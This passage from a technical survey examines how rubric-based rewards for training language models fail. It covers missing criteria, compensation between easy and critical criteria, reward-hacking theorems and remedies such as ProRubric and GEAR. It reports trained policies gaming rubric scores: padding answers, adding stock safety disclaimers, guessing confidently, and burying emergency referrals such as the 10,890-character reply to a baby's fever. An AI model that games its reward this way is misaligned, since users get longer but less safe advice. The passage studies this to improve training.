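After training, answers earned 13.5 points more of the total rubric weight, and almost all of the gain came from presence criteria. Scores for safety disclaimers rose the most, by 35 points, yet judges working without the rubric rated the trained policy's answers slightly less safe. An answer can meet such a criterion by adding a stock sentence about consulting a healthcare provider, without making the rest of its advice any safer.

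HealthBench is less lopsided, with 76.1% of its weight on presence criteria and 22.5% on absence criteria. Other collections may put even more weight on presence criteria. Wang and colleagues report that ResearchQA and RubricHub Science contain only positive criteria, which specify what an answer should cover.

A criterion with a negative weight can still require something to be present, as the neck-pain rubric showed. One way to check is to score a blank answer. It would lose 5 points on that rubric for omitting the warning, so the item tests for presence. HealthBench also penalises answers that place a hormonal contraceptive in a non-hormonal category. A blank answer would not incur that penalty, so this criterion tests for the absence of an error.

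Absence criteria can also have positive weights. Every criterion in Mahmoud and colleagues' training data does, including one that requires that the answer "does not fabricate any eligibility criteria". Counting negative weights would therefore find no absence criteria in that collection and too many in HealthBench. Even the 22.5% could be too high if the classifier mislabeled penalties for omissions as absence criteria.

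Some criteria can be met in two ways. An answer can avoid the pitfall in the bicarbonate rubric by not giving the full 780 mEq, or by giving it and adding a sentence about the risks of overcorrection. Adding the sentence is safer for a policy trained to maximize its score, because it can't lower the score on the other criteria.

Presence criteria are also easier to write. A writer can list the facts in a good reference answer, but it contains no examples of what to avoid. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that nobody can list all the ways an answer may become misleading, bloated, tangential or overconfident.

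### Six kinds of omission

The invented answers in this table illustrate what the bicarbonate and neck-pain rubrics leave out. Each could still get full marks on the criteria printed earlier.

| Missing requirement | An answer that breaks it |
|---|---|
| No errors on points the rubric doesn't cover | Gives the right dose of bicarbonate, then claims that the drug can't affect potassium levels (it can lower them) |
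| Nothing irrelevant | Adds three paragraphs on the history of the mobile phone to good posture advice |
| Doubt that matches the evidence | Presents a lucky guess about the dose as established fact |
| Fit to this user | Recommends phone calls instead of texts to someone who has mentioned being hard of hearing |
| Coherence of the whole | Explains why 150 mEq is the right first dose, then puts 780 mEq in the summary, with a note on overcorrection |
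| Quality that experts recognise but haven't described | Includes every required point, but an experienced doctor finds it poor without being able to say exactly why |

After reading any one of these answers, a rubric writer could easily add a criterion to cover it, such as one about potassium or hearing loss. Writing the criterion beforehand is much harder, because the next answer may be wrong about something else or ignore a different detail of the user's situation.

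The problem with doubt comes from the scoring. Suppose naming the correct dose earns 5 points and the policy has a 30% chance of getting it right. A confident guess earns 1.5 points on average, while admitting uncertainty earns nothing. Training favours guessing however small the chance, as in an exam without negative marking. If a wrong dose cost $p$ points, guessing would pay only when the chance of being right exceeded

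$$\frac{p}{5 + p}$$

A 5-point penalty puts the threshold at 50%, so the policy in this example would score higher on average by answering "I don't know" than by guessing. But the rubric needs such a penalty for every claim that the policy might guess at, including claims that no criterion mentions.

University teachers have encountered the last two omissions in the table when marking essays. *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) describes markers who find that a work does well on each criterion but is mediocre as a whole, or that a work they consider brilliant isn't outstanding on every criterion. Sometimes the marker can name a decisive quality that is missing from the list. In other cases the quality seems to belong to the whole work, and the marker can't define it.

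Markers who have promised students a fixed list of criteria can't openly use another one that occurs to them while reading. Sadler reports that some adjust their marks on the listed criteria until the total matches their overall view. A training judge that gives a separate verdict on each criterion is restricted in the same way, since the reward counts only what is on the list. Sadler's evidence comes from conversations with academics, which show that such cases occur in many subjects, but not how often.

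### The argument that no list is enough

These gaps could be signs of careless rubric writing, which more work would fix. There is also an argument that some gap will always remain:

1. The quality of an open-ended answer depends on more properties than a usable list can contain.
2. People discover some of these properties only when they see an answer that lacks them.
3. Training on the listed properties can make the unlisted ones worse.
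4. Even a small omission can allow the reward to rise while quality falls.

If all four hold, no list that people can actually write guarantees that a higher score means a better policy. The claim is limited to such lists because a gigantic list could in principle assign the right mark to every possible answer when the number of answers is finite. It was finite in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, where policies could write at most 2,000 tokens.

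Published lists for marking essays usually have 6 to 12 criteria, according to Sadler, who once collected more than 50 criteria from such lists and could have continued. Any one list is therefore a sample, and some works will have important features that it omits. Under Sadler's demanding two-part test, a list suffices if nobody can find or create either an outstanding work that does not excel on every criterion or a work that is strong on every criterion but not of high quality.

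The trained medical policy doesn't provide the second kind of counterexample, because its answers met criteria worth only 42.7% of the rubrics' weight. The answers show that a score can rise while other qualities fall, but they don't show what an answer with full marks would be like.

Sadler excludes tasks where the criteria cover everything "quality" means, such as designing a method that will be judged only on whether it works, how efficient it is and how well it handles difficult cases. Following instructions with explicit constraints is closer to such tasks than giving medical advice is, which may be one reason checklists worked well for instruction-following.

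A list of criteria leaves out requirements that nobody foresees, and contracts have the same problem. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function with a contract between an employer and an employee. The comparison rests on the view in law and economics that contracts are usually, and perhaps necessarily, incomplete, meaning that they don't specify the intended behaviour in every situation. People manage because they interpret contracts in light of institutions and shared expectations. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI systems that can fill the gaps in a similar way.

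A language-model judge could do part of this work, since it has learned a good deal about what people expect from medical advice. But explicit aggregation leaves little room for this, because the judge answers only the questions on the list. The comparison with contracts suggests that a rubric for varied tasks is likely to have an important gap, particularly when the policy keeps changing and can develop faults that were absent from its earlier answers. It doesn't prove that every rubric has one.

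**Unlisted qualities can suffer.** Holmstrom and Milgrom's economic model in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) can explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output and workers respond strongly to incentives. They may do so because most jobs involve several tasks, and pay for a measured task draws effort away from the others.

Suppose a worker has ten hours to divide between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and the employer's benefit is the product of the hours spent on each. An even split gives a benefit of 25. If the employer pays by the hour for the measured task alone, the worker has an incentive to spend all ten hours on it, which reduces the benefit to zero. A fixed wage removes the reason to neglect the unmeasured task.

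The comparison holds only for qualities that compete, because a language model doesn't have a fixed supply of effort. Completeness and conciseness compete because text that covers another criterion also makes the answer longer. Other qualities can improve together. For example, Gunjal and colleagues' rubric-trained policy also did better on multiple-choice science questions, which were not part of its reward. The closest equivalent of a fixed wage would be weaker training, with fewer steps or a larger penalty for drifting from the starting model. Mahmoud and colleagues used the same penalty in all four runs, so their results can't show whether a larger one would have preserved conciseness.

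**Small omissions and a theorem.** Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, proved how rarely an imperfect reward is completely safe to increase. They call a true reward and a proxy, such as a rubric score, hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')$$

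Here $J$ is a policy's average reward. If no such pair exists, raising the proxy reward can never lower the true reward, and the two rewards are called unhackable.

The paper's first example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to its owner. Leaving the kitchen out of the reward is harmless, in the sense that no plan that scores higher on the other two rooms is worse overall. But if the reward counts only the attic, the robot gets a higher reward for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the other two. Roughly, an omission is harmless only if everything left out is worth no more in total than the smallest difference in score that the list can produce.

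By that standard, the neck-pain rubric has almost no margin. An answer with posture advice and the phone tip earns 10 points, and an answer with posture advice and the warning earns 9. Suppose the second answer also meets an unlisted requirement worth 2 points and the first doesn't. The second is then better, 11 points to 10, but it still scores lower on the rubric.

Policies that choose answers at random create a stricter problem. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers:

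| Policy | True quality | Rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| Always writes the worst answer | 0 | 0 |
| Always writes the middle answer | 6 | 3 |
| Always writes the best answer | 10 | 10 |
| Writes the best and the worst equally often | 5 | 5 |

The rubric ranks the three answers correctly, but it scores the random mixture higher than the middle answer, even though the mixture is worse on average. If mixtures in any proportion are allowed, the rubric can rank every answer and mixture in order of true quality only if it gives the middle answer exactly 6.

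Skalse and colleagues generalise this to any set of policies that contains an "open set", which roughly means that every action probability can vary a little independently of the others. On such a set, if two rewards are unhackable and neither gives all policies the same value, they must rank every policy identically. This still holds if the set is restricted to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies. The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. Text of limited length can satisfy these assumptions if the "situation" is defined as all the text so far.

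The open-set condition is harder to meet. A model with 7 billion parameters can't adjust its probabilities independently for every possible text, because there are vastly more texts than parameters. The policies it can represent therefore don't contain an open set, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. For infinite sets of this kind, Skalse and colleagues give one example where a safe and useful proxy exists and another where none does.

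According to an earlier theorem, any finite set of policies has a safe proxy that differs from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition: the policies' visit counts, meaning how often each policy is expected to take each action in each situation, must not all lie on one line. If they do, a reward can only rank the policies in one order, reverse that order or treat them all alike. Even with this correction, the theorem doesn't give developers a method for writing the safe proxy.

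A hackable reward does not always lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues note that their definition counts strange policies that training would never reach, and that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice. They also describe a 2020 proof by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell that is more relevant to an incomplete list. When a reward covers only some of the features that matter, optimising it can push the true reward arbitrarily low, provided that each feature has diminishing value and each further gain in one takes more away from the others.

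The argument refutes the claim that a rubric is complete enough to optimise without further checks. It applies equally to a reward model or a judge's single score, so it doesn't show that rubrics are worse than other rewards.

### Would more absence criteria help?

One reply is to give absence criteria more weight. HealthBench's rubrics already do this, and Mahmoud and colleagues found a weaker reversal when they tested the same trained policy on HealthBench prompts. On the 718 prompts where both ways of judging produced a winner, judges using the rubrics preferred the trained policy 68% of the time, while judges without rubrics preferred the untrained model 57% of the time. Overall quality fell by only 0.24 points.

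The rubric-free ratings fell less on HealthBench, which Mahmoud and colleagues consider consistent with its rubrics' better balance. But the policy never trained on those rubrics and the rubric-free judges never saw them, so the rubrics can't explain the smaller drop. The difference must come from the prompts and how the policy answered them, so we can learn little from this comparison about what training on a more balanced rubric would do.

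A general yes/no criterion against errors also doesn't measure how many errors an answer contains. An answer fails "contains no medically incorrect statements" at its first error, and further errors add no penalty under that criterion. This may explain why the trained policy met slightly more of the criteria against false statements than the untrained model did (39.1% against 36.2%), even though the rubric-free judges found the trained policy's answers less accurate. The untrained model already failed most of these criteria, so adding another doubtful claim often carried no penalty. A criterion that counted errors would penalise each one, but the judge would have to check every claim without the rubric supplying the facts.

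Absence criteria also favour saying less. A blank answer meets all of them, so its score equals their share of the weight. If the trained policy kept meeting 42.5% of presence criteria and 49.6% of absence criteria, a blank answer would outscore its average answer once absence criteria had about 46% of the weight. Some lower share might discourage padding without discouraging useful content. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest changing the weights and adding targeted penalties, but they didn't test either. Their results also can't distinguish a missing criterion from one with too little weight.

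### One requirement for every prompt

Viswanathan and colleagues added one item to every checklist, a "universal requirement" on directness, relevance and tone, to stop their policy from writing overviews. This followed earlier work that had added three fixed instructions to deal with a similar problem.

The universal requirement has the maximum weight of 100, but it doesn't dominate the score. One of their checklists, for a question about how dyspraxia affects incident command in the fire service, has five items with weights of 100, 90, 80, 75 and 75. Adding the universal requirement brings the total weight to 520, so it accounts for 19% of the score. An answer that scored 0 on it and 100 on everything else would still score 81. Two of the five original items already require conciseness and no irrelevant information, so the new item mostly reinforces them.

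The resulting policy did improve in comparisons where the judge had no checklist. Its win rate against GPT-4's answers rose from 51.3% to 54.6% on Arena-Hard and from 33.5% to 36.2% on AlpacaEval, two benchmarks of general requests. This is more encouraging than the medical results, where judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model. However, the two experiments differ in much more than the universal requirement. Viswanathan and colleagues trained on fixed pairs of answers to everyday requests, and their main experiments don't isolate the requirement's effect because they don't include a run without it.

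The requirement covers irrelevance and tone, but not accuracy, calibrated uncertainty or coherence. It also combines two questions in one item, which Viswanathan and colleagues advise against in their own standards. Judges often credit such items even when an answer meets only one part.

### A criterion for overall quality

A developer could add an item for the answer's overall quality. In principle this covers everything, including faults nobody predicted. Sadler notes that some marking schemes have such an item but usually treat it like any other criterion. An overall item also counts some things twice, since an answer that gives the wrong dose loses marks for the dose and probably for overall quality too.

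The weight of the overall item is harder to choose. The positive criteria in the bicarbonate rubric add up to 22 points. Suppose the overall item adds 5. An answer that meets every listed criterion but contains a dangerous error elsewhere fails the overall item and scores 22/27. A safe answer that omits the step-by-step calculation and the explanation of the partial correction scores only 20/27, even with full credit for overall quality. The overall item would have to be worth more than 7 points to reverse this ranking, and more than 22 to outweigh all the listed positive criteria combined.

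At that weight, the reward depends mostly on the judge's general impression. Gunjal and colleagues' policy scored lower on HealthBench when trained with that kind of reward than when the judge also had a rubric. Their implicit version is a compromise in which the judge reads the rubric but can also lower the score for a fault it doesn't list. HealthBench scores can't show how often the judge did this, because HealthBench also grades answers against a list.

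## When easy criteria offset a critical one

In a weighted sum, each criterion adds its points regardless of what else the answer gets right or wrong. Enough points elsewhere can therefore offset any failure in the score, even one that nothing else in the answer can make up for. If a patient needs an ambulance and the answer doesn't mention one, good advice about diet doesn't make up for the omission. A sum also can't represent requirements that are valuable only together, such as naming the right drug and giving a safe dose.

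Suppose a user has had chest pain spreading to the left arm for twenty minutes, and the rubric has six criteria. A short answer says that this may be a heart attack and tells the user to call an ambulance now. A long answer lists a heart attack among several possible causes, gives a lot of general advice and suggests booking an appointment.

| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
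| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Names a heart attack as a possible cause | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Lists other possible causes | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Explains which tests a doctor may run | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Gives advice on diet and exercise | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Advises against smoking | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **30** | **15** | **20** |

The long answer scores higher, although a user who followed it could die. It loses 10 points on the ambulance criterion but gains 15 on easier ones, which is called compensation between criteria. This happens even though the judge made no mistake and the list gives the critical criterion the highest weight.

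A large enough weight on the critical criterion would prevent this. In this example, the ambulance criterion would have to be worth more than 15 points. To guarantee that an answer meeting every critical criterion beats any answer that misses one, each critical criterion must outweigh all the optional ones combined. With 20 optional criteria of equal weight, each critical one would need more than 20 times the weight of an optional one.

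### Higher scores, less appropriate answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests whether a model learns during training to offset failure on a critical criterion by meeting easy ones. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on medical prompts from RubricHub, whose rubrics have about 30 criteria each. The reward was the weighted sum of the criterion scores. Doubao-mini judged the answers during training, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded the trained policies. Each main result averages three training runs.

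Answers to HealthBench prompts received two scores. Coverage is the usual score, based on the criteria written for each prompt. Appropriateness is based on separate physician-written criteria that were not used in training. These criteria concern whether the answer gets the decision right for this user, for example whether it clearly states an emergency referral.

Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, with appropriateness falling from 62.5 to 29.5. In repeat 4B runs with more checkpoints, more than half of the fall in appropriateness came in the first 50 of 300 steps.

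One test prompt reads, in full, "My baby has a fever." The trained policy replied with 10,890 characters and failed both physician criteria for this case. One requires an emergency referral that isn't buried in wordy text, and the other requires the answer to ask for missing context or explain what to do in each likely situation.

The size of the drop depends on the grader. DeepSeek-V4-Pro agrees with individual physicians almost as well as they agree with each other (0.62 against 0.65 on a balanced accuracy measure). The drop was also large with GPT-5.6-luna as the grader, from 33.7 to 14.4. It was only 8.2 points with Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge.

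### Crediting groups instead of single criteria

The researchers' remedy, ProRubric, sorts each rubric into two to five groups that follow the stages of a clinical protocol, such as ruling out an emergency and deciding what to do next. A group earns its points only if the answer meets all of its criteria:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k \tilde{w}_k \prod_{i \in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde{w}_k}, \qquad \tilde{w}_k = \sum_{i \in I_k} |w_i|$$

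Here $I_k$ is the set of criteria in group $k$ and $\tilde{w}_k$ is the group's weight. The value of $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 if it doesn't. For a criterion with a negative weight, complying means avoiding the fault it describes.

In the chest-pain example, the ambulance and heart-attack criteria could form one group and the other four criteria a second, each worth 15 points. The long answer then gets nothing for naming a heart attack, so it drops to 15 points and ties with the short one. If it also left out the tests, it would get 0, whereas the plain sum would give it 16. One group can still make up for another, as it does in the tie, because ProRubric still adds up the groups.

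Grouping also changes which improvements raise the reward most. Suppose a policy meets three criteria in a group 90%, 80% and 20% of the time, independently of each other. Under a sum with equal weights, raising any of these rates by one percentage point adds the same amount to the expected reward. Under grouping, the amount added is proportional to the chance that the answer meets the other two criteria, which is 0.72 for the hardest criterion and 0.16 for the easiest. A one-point improvement on the hardest criterion therefore adds 4.5 times as much as one on the easiest.

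Grouping alone can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions. ProRubric therefore has a language model rewrite each group as a short paragraph ending in a failure clause, a condition that voids the group's points whatever else the answer contains. In one training prompt, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The prompt's 32 criteria became four groups, and the group on recognising an emergency carries 59 of the 233 points. It fails if the answer doesn't recommend urgent evaluation, makes the situation sound non-urgent, or doesn't tell the user to avoid eating and drinking. An answer that told the user to go to hospital but didn't mention avoiding food and drink would lose all 59 points.

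The judge reads each paragraph and returns one verdict for the group. The training code never computes the product in the formula, so how strictly the rule is applied depends on the judge.

### An edit test before training

The researchers also tested what each reward encourages, without training a model on it. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how much the reward changed, in points out of 100. In the table, "joint grouping" means ProRubric's groups with the criteria's original wording and no failure clauses.

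| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Joint grouping | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Add a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, naming an item raises the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowers it by less than a harmless paraphrase raises it. If these effects are additive, an answer that makes both changes gains about 6 points. Joint grouping removes the gain from naming an item.

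The needless test does not lower the summed score because no criterion penalizes it. That missing criterion has little to do with compensation. Deleting the key recommendation still lowers the score only slightly under ProRubric, perhaps because many of the untrained model's answers had already failed the relevant group and could lose no more points there.

### Same criteria, different aggregation

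The strongest evidence for compensation comes from training on the same criteria with different aggregation rules. These are the medical results for Qwen3-4B.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria tripled | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Joint grouping, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Implicit aggregation, original wording | 36.7 | 34.9 |
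| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Joint grouping is the cleanest test because it changes only the rule for crediting the criteria and keeps their wording. It recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, about a third. Halving the limit on answer length recovered only about one point.

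ProRubric did no better than implicit aggregation, in which the judge gives a single overall mark. For Qwen3-8B, implicit aggregation scored slightly higher (47.6 against 45.8). Partial credit for a group of criteria also worked as well as all-or-nothing credit, so strict joint requirements are not essential. In all the successful rewards, no criterion earns points by itself. However, implicit aggregation also lets the judge mark an answer down for faults that the checklist doesn't mention, so not all of its success can be attributed to easy criteria offsetting critical ones less.

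Putting everything in one group made ties common. In about two thirds of the sets of sampled answers, every answer received the same reward, so the policy learned nothing from those sets. This may explain the lower coverage.

The reweighting experiment provides little evidence about whether much larger weights would work. The researchers tripled the weight of the 13.5% of criteria they considered critical and gave no weight to formatting criteria and duplicates. In a rubric that started with 30 equally weighted criteria, this leaves about four critical ones with a weight of 3 and about 20 others with a weight of 1. Tripling is not enough, because each critical criterion would need a weight above 20 to ensure that the others could not together make up for failing it.

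Under the weighted sum, a strong penalty for drifting from the starting model brought appropriateness back to 49.3, but coverage rose by only 1.8 points instead of 5.5. ProRubric with a milder penalty reached 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage, which looks like a better compromise.

All the policies trained with these rewards remained less appropriate than the untrained model. Ordinary fine-tuning on RubricHub's published answers, each the best of six by rubric score, avoided this problem. The fine-tuned models scored 66.3 for appropriateness with about the same coverage as ProRubric, though they lost 5.7 points on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Choosing training answers with a rubric evidently doesn't have to reduce appropriateness as reinforcement learning on the weighted sum did.

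With the 4B model, ProRubric averaged 46.9 across seven benchmarks in medicine, science, writing and dialogue, compared with 45.6 for the weighted sum. With the 8B model, the averages were 52.2 and 50.4. ProRubric did slightly worse than the weighted sum on ResearchQA, where answers are meant to cover many points.

### Where the pattern weakens

The researchers ran similar tests in four subjects. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored answers in every subject on the same four questions: whether the answer dealt with the main request first, suited the user's situation, included only helpful material, and separated supported claims from uncertain ones. The table gives the change in this score after training on the weighted sum. The last two columns show how often each judge, without seeing a rubric, preferred the untrained model, as a percentage of the comparisons it decided.

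| Subject | Reward for naming an item | Reward for unrequested material | Change in four-question score | Untrained preferred, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Untrained preferred, GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +7.3 | +22.7 | −28.9 | 65.7 | 93.6 |
| Science | −0.8 | +10.8 | −11.2 | 1.2 | 90.3 |
| Dialogue | +2.4 | +17.9 | −7.1 | 24.3 | 44.9 |
| Writing | +1.3 | +18.9 | +16.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |

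In science, the two judges disagreed. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained policy in 262 of 300 comparisons, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained model in 151 and reached no clear decision in 134. Yet DeepSeek-V4-Pro also gave the trained policy's answers a lower score on the four questions, mainly because almost none of them kept to helpful material. The answers had become more complete but less focused, and the judges weighed those changes differently in their overall preferences, so whether training made the answers worse depends on what the reader wants.

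Writing improved on every measure in the table, even though its reward gave almost as much credit for unrequested material as the medical reward did. The paper doesn't explain this. The edit test can show that a reward encourages padding, but it evidently can't predict whether training will make the answers worse.

Changing only the aggregation also helped less in science. Joint grouping and implicit aggregation recovered at most 3.2 of the 11.2 points lost, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric, which also rewrites the criteria. Science rubrics have far fewer criteria than the others (about 7.5 per question), so we can't tell whether the subject or the type of rubric explains the difference.

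### Credit without its prerequisite

A narrower problem arises when one criterion makes sense only if another holds. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines false credit propagation as reward or penalty from a criterion whose necessary condition is not met. For example, an answer may misread a patient's potassium result but correctly conclude that low potassium is unlikely to explain the symptoms. Adding up the criterion scores still gives full credit for the conclusion.

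Their method, GEAR, has a language model draw a graph of such dependencies for each rubric before training. The score for criterion $i$ is then

$$s_i = p_i \prod_{j \in D_i} \big[1 - (1 - \lambda_{ij})(1 - s_j)\big]$$

Here $p_i$ is the judge's score for criterion $i$, from 0 to 1, and $D_i$ is the set of criteria it depends on. $\lambda_{ij}$ is the share of its credit that criterion $i$ keeps when criterion $j$ fails. It is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when $j$ determines whether $i$ applies. If the judge gives the conclusion about potassium 0.9 and the reading of the result 0.1, and the reading is a strong prerequisite for the conclusion, the conclusion's score falls to 0.9 × (1 − 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 0.25.

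Lv and colleagues trained two policies on medical, writing and legal rubrics, with three runs per setting. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average score was 66.4 with a plain sum, 72.6 with GEAR, and 64.0 with a hard gate that removed all credit when a prerequisite failed. A graph with random links did slightly worse than the plain sum, so GEAR's gain came from its particular links and not from reducing credit in general. Averaged over the two policies, writing the conditions into the criteria and keeping the plain sum produced about half of GEAR's gain.

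With a hard gate, one wrong rejection by the judge can reduce a good answer's reward to zero. If an answer must pass five essential criteria and the judge wrongly rejects each one 10% of the time, a perfect answer gets zero reward 41% of the time. Yu and colleagues nevertheless used such a gate successfully, and also gave zero when an answer only partly met two or more essential criteria. In *RUBAS* (2026), a method for training safer AI agents, breaking one non-negotiable rule gives a whole rubric dimension a penalty score. Programs check most of the criteria in both systems, which probably makes a hard gate safer.

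With GEAR, an answer can still make up for failing one criterion by meeting unrelated ones. In the chest-pain example, advice against smoking doesn't depend on calling an ambulance, so with a graph limited to real dependencies, an answer that never mentions an ambulance would still earn full points for that advice. Lv and colleagues also evaluated their policies mainly with the benchmarks' own rubrics. People preferred GEAR's answers to those trained with the summed score in 72.9% of decided comparisons, but they were judging how well the answers fit the rubric. These results don't show whether GEAR would prevent the fall in appropriateness.

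### Inferring quality from the pattern of verdicts

Weights also don't fully determine how much a criterion counts. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge can correctly score met criteria above unmet ones, yet leave a wider gap on some criteria than on others. If it scores one criterion 0.95 when met and 0.05 when unmet, and another 0.6 when met and 0.4 when unmet, meeting the first adds 0.9 to the reward and meeting the second adds 0.2, even with equal weights.

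Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, replace the fixed weights with a model from educational testing. Item response theory treats the criteria like exam questions that differ in difficulty and in how well they distinguish strong answers from weak ones. The chance that an answer of quality $z$ meets criterion $j$ is

$$P_j(z) = \Phi\big(a_j(z - b_j)\big)$$

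where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $b_j$ is the criterion's difficulty and $a_j$ its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of passing rises with quality. A small network estimates both values from the prompt and the criterion's text. The reward is the value of $z$ that best explains all the verdicts on the answer, combined with a prior that favours average quality.

If two equally weighted criteria have difficulties of 0 and 2, a summed reward gives half the points to an answer that meets only one of them. An item response reward with a discrimination of 1 and a standard normal prior gives about 0.43 to an answer that meets only the easier criterion and about 0.62 to one that meets only the harder one.

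On Qwen3.5-4B, this reward raised the share of criteria met by 1.7 points over the weighted sum, averaged over four datasets. It made almost no difference on two other models, and each result comes from a single training run. The method can also choose which criteria to judge. With half the criteria judged, it scored within 0.1 points of the weighted sum that used all of them.

The method changes how much each criterion adds to the reward, but easy criteria can still offset a critical one. Yazdani and colleagues prove that meeting one more criterion always raises the reward if the other verdicts and the criteria's estimated values stay the same, so a response that misses an emergency still gets some reward for easy advice. Difficulty is also different from importance. Telling someone to call an ambulance may be easy, while an obscure detail may be hard to include and matter very little. The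 model also assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying quality, which is doubtful when making a response more complete makes it less focused.

### Compensation or missing criteria?

Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar conflict between rubric scores and rubric-free judgements, and suggested that the rubrics lacked criteria against padding and errors. They describe their evidence as correlational. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that the conflict comes from how the criterion scores are combined, not from the medical criteria themselves.

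If missing criteria were the whole cause, regrouping the same criteria should change nothing. Adding one more criterion to the sum should do little if compensation were the whole cause, since the policy could make up for failing that one too. The researchers tested both explanations by adding a fixed criterion to every medical rubric. It requires the answer to address the question, stay within its scope and suit the user, and it has the same weight as an average ProRubric group. The table gives appropriateness for Qwen3-4B, which was 54.1 before training.

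| Aggregation | Original criteria | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |
| Implicit aggregation | 36.7 | 44.1 |

Both predictions failed. Adding the criterion raised appropriateness by 6 to 8 points, and changing the aggregation raised it by 9 to 11. Together, the changes recovered about 17 or 18 of the 28 points lost. The added criterion covers nearly the same things as the physician criteria used in the test, so its effect may be smaller on other measures of quality.

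The explanations also overlap. The physician criteria were absent from the training rubrics, so the policy could not have been trading them off directly against easier ones. If no criterion penalises padding, extra text does not lower the reward, and rewarding each item separately and summing the results gives the policy an incentive to add it. Joint grouping removes some of that incentive even though the rubric still has no criterion against padding.

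Whether offsetting or missing requirements better explains a policy's faults should depend on how much of the rubric the policy meets. The medical answers that Mahmoud and colleagues studied earned less than half of the total weight, which left plenty of room for points from easy criteria to make up for missed critical ones. If a policy met every criterion, any remaining faults would have to come from requirements missing from the rubric.

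## Do rubrics reduce length bias?

Answers may grow longer under a rubric reward without length bias, because the extra sentences may meet criteria worth meeting. We therefore need to find out whether a judge with a rubric gives more credit for the same content in more words, whether longer answers meet more criteria, and whether policies trained on rubric scores write longer answers.

Good judges seem to give little credit for length alone, though nobody has tested this cleanly. However, longer answers meet more criteria. Most policies with reported output lengths wrote 1.6 to 4 times as much after training, but those in one study wrote about half as much.

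### The same content in more words

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had two language models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. Each model answered at three levels of reasoning effort, and the resulting six configurations then graded all the answers. The graders had marking criteria for 18 of the questions and an official answer for 16.

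Within a typical question, longer answers scored higher. The median rank correlation between length and score was between 0.60 and 0.74 for every judge. But the two models scored almost the same overall, even though Luna's answers averaged about 230 characters and Sonnet's about 520. Luna earned 86.8% of the marks and Sonnet 87.5%. At high reasoning effort, Luna's answers were less than half as long as Sonnet's and scored 5.5 points higher.

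Lin concludes that the judges rewarded answers for the criteria they covered, and that length merely correlated with coverage. This is plausible, but the comparison doesn't hold content fixed. If Sonnet's answers were slightly worse, a small bonus for length could have raised their scores to match Luna's. The nearly equal averages are also hard to reconcile with the high correlations. If the longest answers to a question usually came from Sonnet, correlations this high suggest that Sonnet did better on most questions and much worse on a few. The averages could then hide a small advantage for length on most questions.

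The experiment also can't show that the rubric removed a bias, because Lin didn't repeat the length comparison without the rubric. In a separate test on 12 of the questions, agreement between judges was 0.880 with the full rubric, 0.888 with the official answer but no criteria, and 0.628 with neither, on a scale where 1 means the judges are interchangeable. If the grading material did protect against length bias, the official answer may have contributed more than the criteria.

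*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* came closer to holding content fixed by adding the same material to the untrained model's answers in two ways, either at the end or worked into the text. The worked-in versions were about 14% to 17% longer. The table shows how much each version raised the weighted-sum reward, in points out of 100, for answers whose two versions were similar in length.

| Subject | Material added at the end | Material worked in (longer) | Answers compared |
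|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | +41.4 | +40.3 | 35 |
| Science | +19.5 | +18.4 | 108 |

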